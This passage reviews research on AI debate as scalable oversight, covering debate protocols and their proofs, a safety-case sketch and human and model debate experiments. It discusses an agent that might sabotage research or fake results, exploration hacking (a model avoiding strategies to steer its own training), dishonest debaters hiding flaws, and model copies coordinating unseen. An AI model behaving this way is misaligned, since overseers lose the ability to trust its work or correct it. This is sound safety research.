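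Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If a person splits a question into parts that include one the model can't answer, the result may look just like a sound answer unless someone expands the entire tree of subquestions. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that any method of scalable oversight could run into this problem once people can't reliably supervise the models. He also said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. If so, experiments with these models could easily miss a failure that depends on long arguments.

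Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument would have to be small enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. The protocols developed since then work within these limits. Doubly-efficient debate needs an argument that the debaters can write out in full, while the two later protocols need a robust one.

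### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023, Alice writes out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob goes through it and points to a wrong step, and the judge rules on it. Alice can no longer hide a mistake in an unexpanded part of the argument, so the honest debater's work stays polynomial. According to Li and colleagues, the judge may need to answer just one question.

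The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the written argument it requires. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. In an ordinary debate, the two sides could narrow their dispute to one fact that the judge could look up, such as which version of a software library is in use. In doubly-efficient debate, the model has to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

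Barnes and Christiano had already noted that if debaters can write out everything, the debate could be skipped and every step checked by a model trained to imitate a human. Doubly-efficient debate still has the advantage that a real person decides the one step in dispute. But an argument that a person could follow may be far longer than the reasoning that led the model to its answer. If so, the model may have the correct answer and still be unable to write out the argument.

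### Putting odds on the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, still follows a short path through a large argument, but Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

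Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten sub-claims, all of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess and would be right one time in ten. Now he can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If the judge settles one sub-claim and Alice has bet that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

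$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

She can't profit from an error that she can't locate either.

In a longer debate, Alice divides the chosen sub-claim again and Bob estimates the probabilities of the new parts. If these estimates imply a different probability for the sub-claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice earns a reward for having predicted whether it would be higher or lower. The human judge decides only the last round. The possible rewards grow each round, so Bob can't profit by giving false probabilities early and accurate ones later.

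Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she knows the answer to every sub-claim and her argument is stable. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob with not much more computation than she has can hold her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore lowers her reward, and if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it, she answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium.

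The condition that her argument be *stable* limits how much small errors can matter. Suppose each answer to a sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every such ε and however the errors are related to one another, the probability that they change the conclusion is at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend much on any few pieces of evidence. The definition doesn't assume that errors are independent, which is an advantage over the majority votes that might protect iterated amplification.

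Without stability, a dishonest Bob could defeat a true claim. If a conclusion needs 99 sub-claims and all are true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 1% chance of being the false one. This makes the conclusion look false, and Alice gains very little by proving any single sub-claim true. The protocol can't distinguish this from a false argument with one hidden flaw, so it may reject both. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this the safer error, because an honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice whose argument is unstable. However, some correct answers go unrewarded even when both debaters know they are correct.

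The protocol has other limitations. Its guarantee concerns the average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict on any particular one. The computation Bob needs grows in proportion to 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims, about a billion for ten and more than 10<sup>89</sup> for 99. The proof uses the correct answers to construct a good Bob, so it shows that one exists but leaves open whether training would find one.

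The original preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the proof of the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 version, with all three as co-authors, uses the definition given here. This version also shows that stability is the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists already used to study how many questions a randomised verifier must ask. The connection led to a simpler protocol.

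### Checking one piece of evidence at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues described a debate in which Bob doesn't even have to estimate probabilities:

1. Alice gives her answer to the question.
2. She divides the question into sub-claims and says which are true. By a rule agreed at the start, such as a majority vote, these must add up to her answer, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If this exceeds an agreed limit, she loses.
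4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the human judge decides the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Li and his co-authors illustrate this with an AI agent that has written a research paper in social science. Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions by saying that most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers, so that 50 make a majority, and Alice says that 66 of them count in her favour. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 claims must then be lies, and Bob has a chance of at least

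$$\frac{17}{66} \approx 0.26$$

of picking one at random. He doesn't have to know anything about the papers.

Each paper's correctness may depend on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. If Alice says two-thirds are true at every level, Bob has at least about a one-in-four chance of going from one lie to another each time. With three levels, he reaches a lie that the judge can recognise in at least

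$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{64}$$

of debates. Most runs will therefore miss, but an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to expose her. After 191 runs, the probability of catching a false conclusion at least once is 95%, since (63/64)<sup>191</sup> is just under 0.05. Checking the whole tree would mean checking 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 claims.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. One lie among the 50 would reverse the majority, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking it. Over three levels, his chance would be one in 125,000, and 95% confidence would take about 374,000 runs. With the limit on sensitivity set at 4, Alice loses as soon as she makes this claim, even if it is true. To win, she has to support her conclusion in a different way.

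Fractional block sensitivity extends the calculation to rules other than majority votes. Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>*, which can't be negative. Call a set of sub-claims *critical* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight for which every critical set has a weight of at least 1:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every critical set } B.$$

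Bob then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies form a critical set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a critical set. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.

The weights can differ. If the conclusion also depended on one document being genuine, that document alone would be a critical set and would get a weight of 1, raising the total to about 4.9. Bob would then check the document about a fifth of the time. The robustness condition of Chen, Kalai and Xi, which in effect weights all answers equally, would exclude a conclusion that a single answer can overturn.

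This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, so neither needs to know the other's strategy to play well. The guarantee also holds for every individual question if the debate is repeated enough times. Bob's calculations are easy for a simple rule such as a majority vote, and avoid the enormous factor that 99 sub-claims would add in prover–estimator debate.

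Alice has the harder task. She must find a stable argument and answer every sub-claim in it correctly, including those that end in a human judgement. If the judge surprised an honest Alice once in a hundred questions, she would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. A practical version would have to tolerate occasional losses, so it would need more runs to tell an unlucky honest debater from a liar.

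### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better with the same argument. They made the task as easy as they could for the checker, which combines an honest Bob with the judge. The checker sees Alice's entire tree of claims, can talk to her as much as it likes, and can choose each question in the light of earlier answers. They counted only how many times the checker consults human judgement.

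A flaw can be hidden where a checker is least likely to look. Suppose a conclusion is true and 66 of 99 papers support it. If someone picked 17 of the 66 at random, each would have a probability of about 0.26 of being picked. So there must be at least one set of 17 for which the checker's questions have, on average, at most that chance of asking about a paper in the set. Now suppose a second world differs only in that those 17 papers don't support the conclusion. Only 49 papers support it there, so it is false, but the checker will notice a difference only if it asks about one of the 17.

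The same construction works at every level. With three levels, a question to the judge has at most about a 1-in-59 chance of revealing which world the checker is in, so any checker must ask at least 53 questions to be right 95% of the time in both worlds. The new protocol uses about 190, so a better one might reduce the number by a constant factor. But each extra level multiplies the minimum by almost four. In general, any protocol's number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels, and the new protocol needs only slightly more than that.

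The result concerns a particular tree of claims, so Alice may still find another argument for the same conclusion with lower sensitivity or fewer levels. The proof also assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

Its most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The only way to learn the judge's answer to a question is to ask, and answers to similar questions give no information about it. Real people are more predictable, and a model trained on human writing can often guess their answers. Nobody has yet turned this predictability into an assumption precise enough for a better protocol. The single-prover theorem IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier can gain when the computation is not a black box, but Li and his co-authors consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.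 They also leave open whether Bob could exploit the fact that Alice's computation is also limited.

### Which questions have stable arguments

How much these protocols can do depends largely on how a conclusion combines its evidence. For 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the calculation gives:

| The conclusion requires | Alice says that | Sensitivity ρ | One run catches a false conclusion at least one time in |
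|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sub-claim | 1 is true | 1 | 1 |
| A majority | 66 are true | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority | 55 are true | 9.2 | 770 |
| A majority | 50 are true | 50 | 125,000 |
| Every sub-claim | 99 are true | 99 | 970,299 |

The first and last rows show an asymmetry that is awkward for safety. The claim that a program has a security hole can rest on a single example, which Bob can examine every time. But the claim that it has none depends on every part being sound, so random checking is no better than searching the entire program. Under a strict limit on sensitivity, the protocol can confirm that something is dangerous but will reject a straightforward argument that it is safe.

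People can sometimes design a system to make its safety argument more stable. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, the disaster can happen only if all three fail, and the sensitivity at that level is 1. But each safeguard may itself depend on a long list of conditions that must all hold.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable in subjects that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. For software, they suggest that Alice provide enough overlapping tests that the code probably works even if some tests prove little. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one false step can ruin them. But debaters could write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and keep prover–estimator debate for less exact claims. This division would work well if every question belonged clearly to one type or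 could be broken into parts that did.

The physics debates suggest that many do not. Honest arguments in those debates could also be chains of many claims, where an error in any one would undermine the rest. A computer couldn't check their informal reasoning, and the newer protocols would reject the most fragile honest arguments along with the dishonest ones.

Changing the question can also produce a stable answer. For example, counting papers gives a stable answer to whether most of the literature supports an assumption, but this establishes whether the assumption is true only if the literature is generally right. A bias that affects most of the papers would mislead Alice, Bob and the judge alike. The protocol assumes that the agreed rule for combining evidence is correct, so a person still has to decide whether that rule is appropriate.

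### What more capable debaters buy

As Alice becomes more capable, she can answer harder sub-claims and search for more stable ways to support a conclusion, so debate can settle questions it previously could not. Better debaters also find flaws they would once have missed, although no theorem guarantees that they will find the flaws in an equally improved opponent's arguments.

More computation also helps if the arguments are stable. At a sensitivity of 4, a thousand times as many runs allow about five more levels. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, those five levels make the tree more than nine billion times larger. If a conclusion needs every sub-claim to be true, the same increase in runs covers a tree only about a thousand times larger, which is no better than exhaustive checking.

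Every run also ends with a question to the judge, so the number of human answers needed grows a thousandfold if there are a thousand times as many runs. A model trained to predict the judge could supply most of these answers, but its mistakes would then affect the verdicts. During training, developers could instead hold one debate per question and make the penalty for losing more than 64 times the gain from a false answer. In the three-level example, a debater would then lose more than it gained by lying, on average. However, a model may not learn well from such rare and heavy penalties.

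A more capable Bob doesn't strengthen the 2026 protocol's guarantee, because a simple program could choose the sub-claims for him. In practice, a knowledgeable Bob could do better by more often checking the papers he finds suspicious. But this helps only when his suspicions are well founded, which they aren't with obfuscated arguments.

Greater capability may also widen the gap between what a model knows and what it can demonstrate. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justifiably 90% confident of many more things than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. They have learned from experience to trust certain concepts and approaches, often without an argument from simpler principles. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance may have no chain of small claims to support the diagnosis. A model that learns more from data will probably have more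 knowledge of this kind.

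## Whether training reaches the behaviour that the proofs describe

The proofs about debate establish which strategies win a game, but developers can't write such a strategy into a model. They reward the model for winning and adjust its weights slightly after each batch of debates, and the model learns whatever strategy this process finds. If training settles on a strategy other than the one in the proof, the proof doesn't apply to the model.

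### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent runs in an offline datacentre, where developers send it questions that don't involve value judgements. It does one or two weeks of human work in about twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

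The developers train the agent by debate, and their argument that it is safe has four premises:

| Premise | What theory can offer | What needs experiments or new methods |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards correct answers | Proofs about particular debate protocols | Whether judges are accurate enough and real arguments are stable |
| Training has reached the game's equilibrium | A proof that suitable models exist | Whether training finds them |
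| Continued training keeps errors rare during use | Bounds on the average loss | Whether the updates work and come often enough |
| Rare errors can't add up to a disaster | A calculation from the error rate | How many bad actions sabotage would take, and whether separate runs can coordinate |

Buhl and her co-authors call this kind of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*, meaning that high performance in training would imply approximate alignment. Under the guarantee, a model that plays the game almost perfectly answers almost all questions correctly, but developers still have to find out whether their own model plays that well.

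*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), by a co-author of the sketch, presents this as a middle course between testing a model and proving that it never produces unsafe output. Tests can't cover every situation in advance, and such a proof seems very hard to get. Pfau hopes instead to prove that the end point of training is safe and to collect evidence that training has reached it.

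### Whether the game rewards the truth

To argue that debate rewards correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compare it with a procedure far too long to carry out. The procedure writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge, or a model that simulates one, about each line of argument. Theorists can show that debate reaches nearly the same answers. Their sketch relied on prover–estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time and now has a proof for stable arguments.

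No theorem shows that the resource-intensive procedure gives true answers. A debater could switch the meaning of a word between branches, and judges who see only the end of a branch wouldn't notice. Prover–estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that can expose this trick. The judges may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic errors. Researchers could measure systematic errors in mathematics by comparing verdicts with known answers, although people may judge worse on questions where nobody knows the answer.

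### Whether training has finished

A developer can easily see when rewards stop rising, but this shows only that small changes to either debater no longer help. A very different strategy may still do much better. Suppose Alice defends a false answer and Bob never tries the one objection that would defeat it. Both debaters' rewards can stay level for as long as training continues, because training only reinforces moves that a model makes.

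Bob may never have come across the objection. He may also be avoiding it, which would be *exploration hacking*, where a model doesn't try a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues regard exploration hacking as the main threat to convergence, though they admit this is mostly a hunch, and they don't know how to rule it out. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing about as well as she could. But if the same model plays both sides, Bob could hold back too. Another idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and treat the best one as the minimum the untrusted model should have discovered.

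Theory offers little help here so far. The sketch cites a result that players can find an equilibrium quickly when one player commits first and the game is small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. Pfau notes that proofs of efficient convergence exist for training problems with a simple bowl-shaped loss, but that today's models don't fit that description. *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, asks whether theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training reaches an honest equilibrium. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on the second question. A protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, such as the one by Li and colleagues, makes honest behaviour easier to reach through training but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

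The evidence for convergence could also weaken as models improve. The sketch assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman, partly so that it can't manipulate its own training by working out how its weights will change.

### From rare errors to safe use

Once the agent is in use, it meets new kinds of questions, so the developers keep debating its actions and updating it. Let *D* be the most harm that one decision can do, *m* the number of decisions between updates, *T* the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that remains at the equilibrium. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss should then be at most, up to a constant factor,

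$$D\,m\sqrt{T} + D\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The square-root term is the loss from adapting. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the loss per decision shrinks. The ε′ term is the loss from flaws in the game and its judges, which doesn't shrink per decision. With *D* = 1, *m* = 10 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the loss after a million decisions is 10,000 from adapting and 1,000 from the flaws. After ten billion decisions, it is one million from adapting and ten million from the flaws. More training can't remove the loss from flaws without better judging or a better game.

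The remaining errors might still be harmless if sabotage requires many bad actions. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If errors were independent, about one run in nine million would contain enough bad actions for sabotage. But a model could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, and have the same average. A low error rate is therefore not enough without evidence about how errors cluster. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

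Pfau adds that a series of answers can mislead a company over time even if each one is reasonable, for example by steering it away from a useful line of research. The argument fails altogether in settings where a few errors could do enormous harm. Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for a system's alignment this way, and they offer the sketch mainly to show what is missing.

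### Learning to play a very large game

Research on learning in games gives more reason to expect convergence. The obvious difficulty with debate is the number of possible moves. If a reply can contain 1,000 bits of text, a debater has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible replies, a number with 302 digits.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, measure learning by *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by making the best single move in every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. An existing algorithm keeps total regret after *T* rounds to the order of

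$$\sqrt{T \ln N},$$

where *N* is the number of possible moves and each round pays between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds random noise to every move's past score and plays the move with the highest total. Chen and her co-authors designed another that also limits a second kind of regret, which matters in games that aren't zero-sum.

For 2<sup>1000</sup> moves, ln *N* is about 693. If we ignore the constant factor, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds and to 0.01 after about 7 million. Doubling the length of replies squares the number of possible replies but only doubles the number of rounds needed.

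Both algorithms assume an *optimisation oracle*, a black box that finds the best of all *N* moves in a single step, even after the noise has changed the scores. This is a demanding assumption for debate, because the best reply to an obfuscated argument might be to point out the hidden flaw, which no real model can find. The result shows that the number of possible sentences need not prevent learning, but it doesn't show that a model can find the right one.

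A model's average play over the course of training can also differ from its final play. Two people learning rock-paper-scissors may keep switching from one favourite move to the next, so that each move comes up a third of the time overall even though neither person ever plays a balanced strategy. Similarly, a developer who deploys only the last version of a model may not get the average behaviour of all its versions.

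Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. The judge was right more often when the researchers varied both the scores the debaters saw and the debaters' choice of words. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.045) and came from the best of three variants. The researchers didn't train the models, so the experiment gives little evidence about convergence.

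Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, use the fact that very few sentences make sensible arguments. Suppose that only *r* of the *N* moves are any good, and nobody tells the players which. The new algorithm limits *swap regret*, which is what a player would have gained by replacing each move, wherever it occurred, with another. The limit is of the order of

$$\sqrt{T r^3 \ln r},$$

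and doesn't depend on *N* at all. Again without constants, the average falls to 0.1 after about 230,000 rounds if there are ten good moves, and after about 460 million if there are a hundred.

This algorithm also needs an optimisation oracle, and every good move has to beat every bad one whatever the opponent does. The second condition is plausible if "good" means grammatical and relevant. But a convincing lie is also grammatical and relevant, so the players would learn to avoid nonsense without necessarily learning to be honest. Buzaglo and colleagues ran no experiments, and they name a version for large language models as the most important next step.

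### Learning what the judge will accept

In these games the payoffs are fixed and the oracle can search them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the debaters therefore never have to learn how the judge decides, and that the equilibrium answer is correct by assumption. Their model makes neither simplification. In each round, Alice proposes yes or no as the answer to a question, and the judge gives a verdict on the arguments that she and Bob make. The debaters know a range of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge uses, and they never see the correct answer. Alice makes a mistake whenever she proposes the wrong answer.

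Lechner and her co-authors compare opposed debaters with debaters who cooperate to minimise mistakes. In one example, the judge reveals the answer to a special question whatever the debaters argue. The correct answer to every other question is "no", but Alice must defend it with one of two arguments. Only one of them works, and which one changes unpredictably from question to question. Cooperating debaters always propose "no" on the ordinary questions and remember the verdict on the special one, so they make at most one mistake.

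In the worst case, an opposed Alice can't avoid losing half of the ordinary debates. If she tosses a coin whenever the special question comes up, she loses half of those debates too, so her worst case is no worse. Her strategy is therefore optimal by that standard, even though she will be wrong half the time forever if the special question comes up in every round.

An Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst case as the coin-tosser and makes at most one mistake. The example therefore shows that opposed debaters can learn, although worst-case optimality doesn't require them to. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that learning can be impossible for them. Ordinary training, which reinforces whatever has just won, would probably find the better strategy.

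Opposed debaters also do well in theory if Bob's losses are counted in the right way. If Bob cares only about his worst-case losses, all his strategies are equally good, because in the worst case Alice always has an unanswerable argument. He may therefore never object. In a second example, this leaves Alice wrong in every round with a probability of one in four. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses Bob could have avoided, and prove that Alice's mistakes never exceed her own losses plus Bob's avoidable ones. In the second example, if Bob always objects, Alice loses only 1.5 debates on average before she finds the right answer and the argument for it.

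They suggest that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. But it would be hard to set up, because the cooperating debaters in the theory aim to minimise wrong answers, and developers can't reward that directly when they don't know the right answers. They can only reward verdicts, and two models that both gain from a favourable verdict have no reason to expose each other's errors.

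### What a wrong verdict costs

A judge's mistakes can cause even fully cooperating debaters to make more mistakes. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make in the worst case if they don't use randomness and the judge is always right. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every *d* there is a game in which *k* wrong verdicts cause any debaters to make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes.

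Suppose *d* = 10 and the same question comes up repeatedly, with 40 possible arguments. The correct answer is yes if one of them convinces the judge and no if none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between proposing yes and no while they search, they make ten mistakes. If the judge may wrongly reject the good argument up to ten times, the debaters have to try each argument eleven times, which takes 220 rounds, and they make 110 mistakes. Cleverer strategies can improve on this only by a constant factor. For games in general, the researchers give a strategy that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average.

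In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after every round, apart from *k* rounds in which the answer shown is wrong. Lechner and colleagues cite a known limit on the mistakes of about

$$k + \sqrt{kL} + L,$$

where *L* plays the same part as *d*. With both set to 10, 1% of the feedback wrong, and constant factors left out, the contrast looks like this:

| Rounds | Wrong feedback (*k*) | Mistakes in ordinary online learning | Mistakes in the worst debate games |
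|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 142 (1.4%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,326 (1.03%) | 100,000 (10%) |

When 1% of the feedback is wrong, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches 1%, but the debaters' rate can stay ten times higher. One wrong verdict can lead the debaters to abandon the only argument that would have settled the question, and they then keep guessing until they happen to try it again. A wrong label causes an ordinary learner to make only about one mistake.

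Errors need not come at the worst possible moment to do damage. In another of the paper's games, the correct answer is the same for every question, and on each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who choose arguments at random get a correct verdict three times in four, and by following the majority they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, verdicts are right only

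$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of the time, and the debaters can do no better than guess. A learner who saw the answers themselves, with a third of them wrong, would soon work out which was correct.

The researchers built these games to be difficult, and nobody has measured *d* for a real judge and a real subject. But the results are directly relevant to the safety case, which depends on judges having only a small systematic error. If *d* were 10 and developers wanted a model that was wrong 1% of the time, the judge might have to be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

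### Learned knowledge and computing power

Lechner and colleagues also doubt that the complexity results describe the advantage AI systems will have over people. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard model of a computer, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any machine anyone could build. Such a computer is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP efficiently, let alone those in PSPACE. When a program seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. They conclude that a model's advantage more likely comes from what it has learned.

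This is plausible as a description of real models, and Irving and colleagues never expected a model to solve every problem in PSPACE. But their theorem is about how much a weak judge can settle if the debaters know the winning moves, regardless of how they learned them. Doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater to polynomial time, so it doesn't even require that debater to have unusual computing power.

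The thesis is also consistent with machines having an enormous advantage over people in computation. A check with a trillion simple steps is routine for a computer, but a person doing one step per second would need more than 30,000 years to finish it. Supervising work of that size is a problem even if no machine ever solves a hard problem in PSPACE.

The objection has more force when what the model has learned is itself the evidence. The judge can check a flaw that Bob finds through experience, but has no chain of claims to check when an answer rests on patterns that nobody can put into words, like a doctor's diagnosis at a glance. The debaters could then cite records of similar cases, and random checks of those records might work if enough of them agreed. Buhl and colleagues have a similar worry about AI research, where good judgement about which projects to pursue may be hard to defend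 step by step.

The learning model of Lechner and colleagues doesn't cover this case either. In that model, every correct answer has, by definition, arguments that would convince the judge. The debaters have to discover those arguments, but they never know anything they couldn't in principle show the judge.

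## What experiments show as models grow stronger

Real judges may reject true answers and approve false ones, and stronger debaters could make these errors more or less common. To find out which, researchers can strengthen the debaters, keep the judge the same and count how many verdicts are right. They can do this only with questions whose answers they already know, so they have to use these as substitutes for the harder questions that debate is meant to settle.

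### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Two debaters had access to the story, which the judge had never read. One defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

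The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single expert who defends one answer. That answer is right half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also resembles everyday use of AI because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer usually hears from only one model.

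Judges said how likely they thought each answer was and decided when to stop. Their score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who is 90% sure of the right answer after continuing three times scores −0.30, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.47. Calling it fifty-fifty at the start scores −1.

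In debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies with people (p = 0.04). The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. They were also the only setting where the average judge scored better than −1.

When GPT-4 replaced the students as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was worse than the students at finding evidence and answering an opponent, so the switch from GPT-4 to students can be treated as an increase in the debaters' strength. With the students, accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the students differed from GPT-4 in more than skill. For instance, when GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often if it defended the wrong answer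 (87%) than the right one (74%), whereas with dishonest human consultants they were right only 60% of the time.

The judges' mistakes also suggest that more skilled participants would make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, a dishonest consultant had hidden the key evidence from them, and a more skilled consultant would do this more often. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues could not rule out that the dishonest debaters in their experiment had missed a winning strategy.

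Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question, with language models as debaters, and varied the debaters' strength in finer steps. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one it expected to persuade the judge. In some cases a model also criticised the arguments and the debater revised them. The debaters' weights never changed, so the method selected for persuasiveness without training the debaters.

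The researchers made 20 debaters this way and gave them Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A debater rated *g* points above its opponent should win a share of their debates equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g/400}},$$

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points. Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Judges therefore became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy they became less accurate, because persuasion helped the liars more. Both trends also appeared with judge models that had played no part in selecting the arguments.

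Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88% with the most persuasive debaters, compared with 54% and 78% in consultancy and 48% and 60% without any help. This is the clearest evidence so far that verdicts can become more reliable when only the debaters improve. However, the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story.

### Missing information and missing ability

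When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the story, it judged the answers correctly 92.5% of the time. The judges in the debates therefore lacked little besides the text. A debater could often supply the relevant part by quoting it, and the judge could trust the quotation because a program had checked it against the original. The debaters in the 2018 pixel experiment also had information that the judge lacked.

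If two relatives disagree about whether a will leaves a house to a niece, a judge who hasn't seen the will can settle the matter once someone quotes the right clause. But if two mathematicians disagree about whether one line of a proof follows from the line before, the judge can read the whole proof and still not know who is right. Quotations won't help, and an explanation helps only if the judge can tell a good one from a bad one. People who supervise a superhuman model will often be in this second position, and a more capable model can widen the gap in understanding in a way that it can't when the judge only needs to see a text.

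*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but by less than in the experiments where the story was hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. This makes the advantage over consultancy less impressive, because a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time can leave the judge less accurate than with no help, and a method may therefore beat consultancy without improving the judge's accuracy.

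In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let each model argue for what it believed. A *proposer* answers a question and defends the answer, a *critic* agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge, which sees the whole problem, decides whether the answer is right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer argues alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids.

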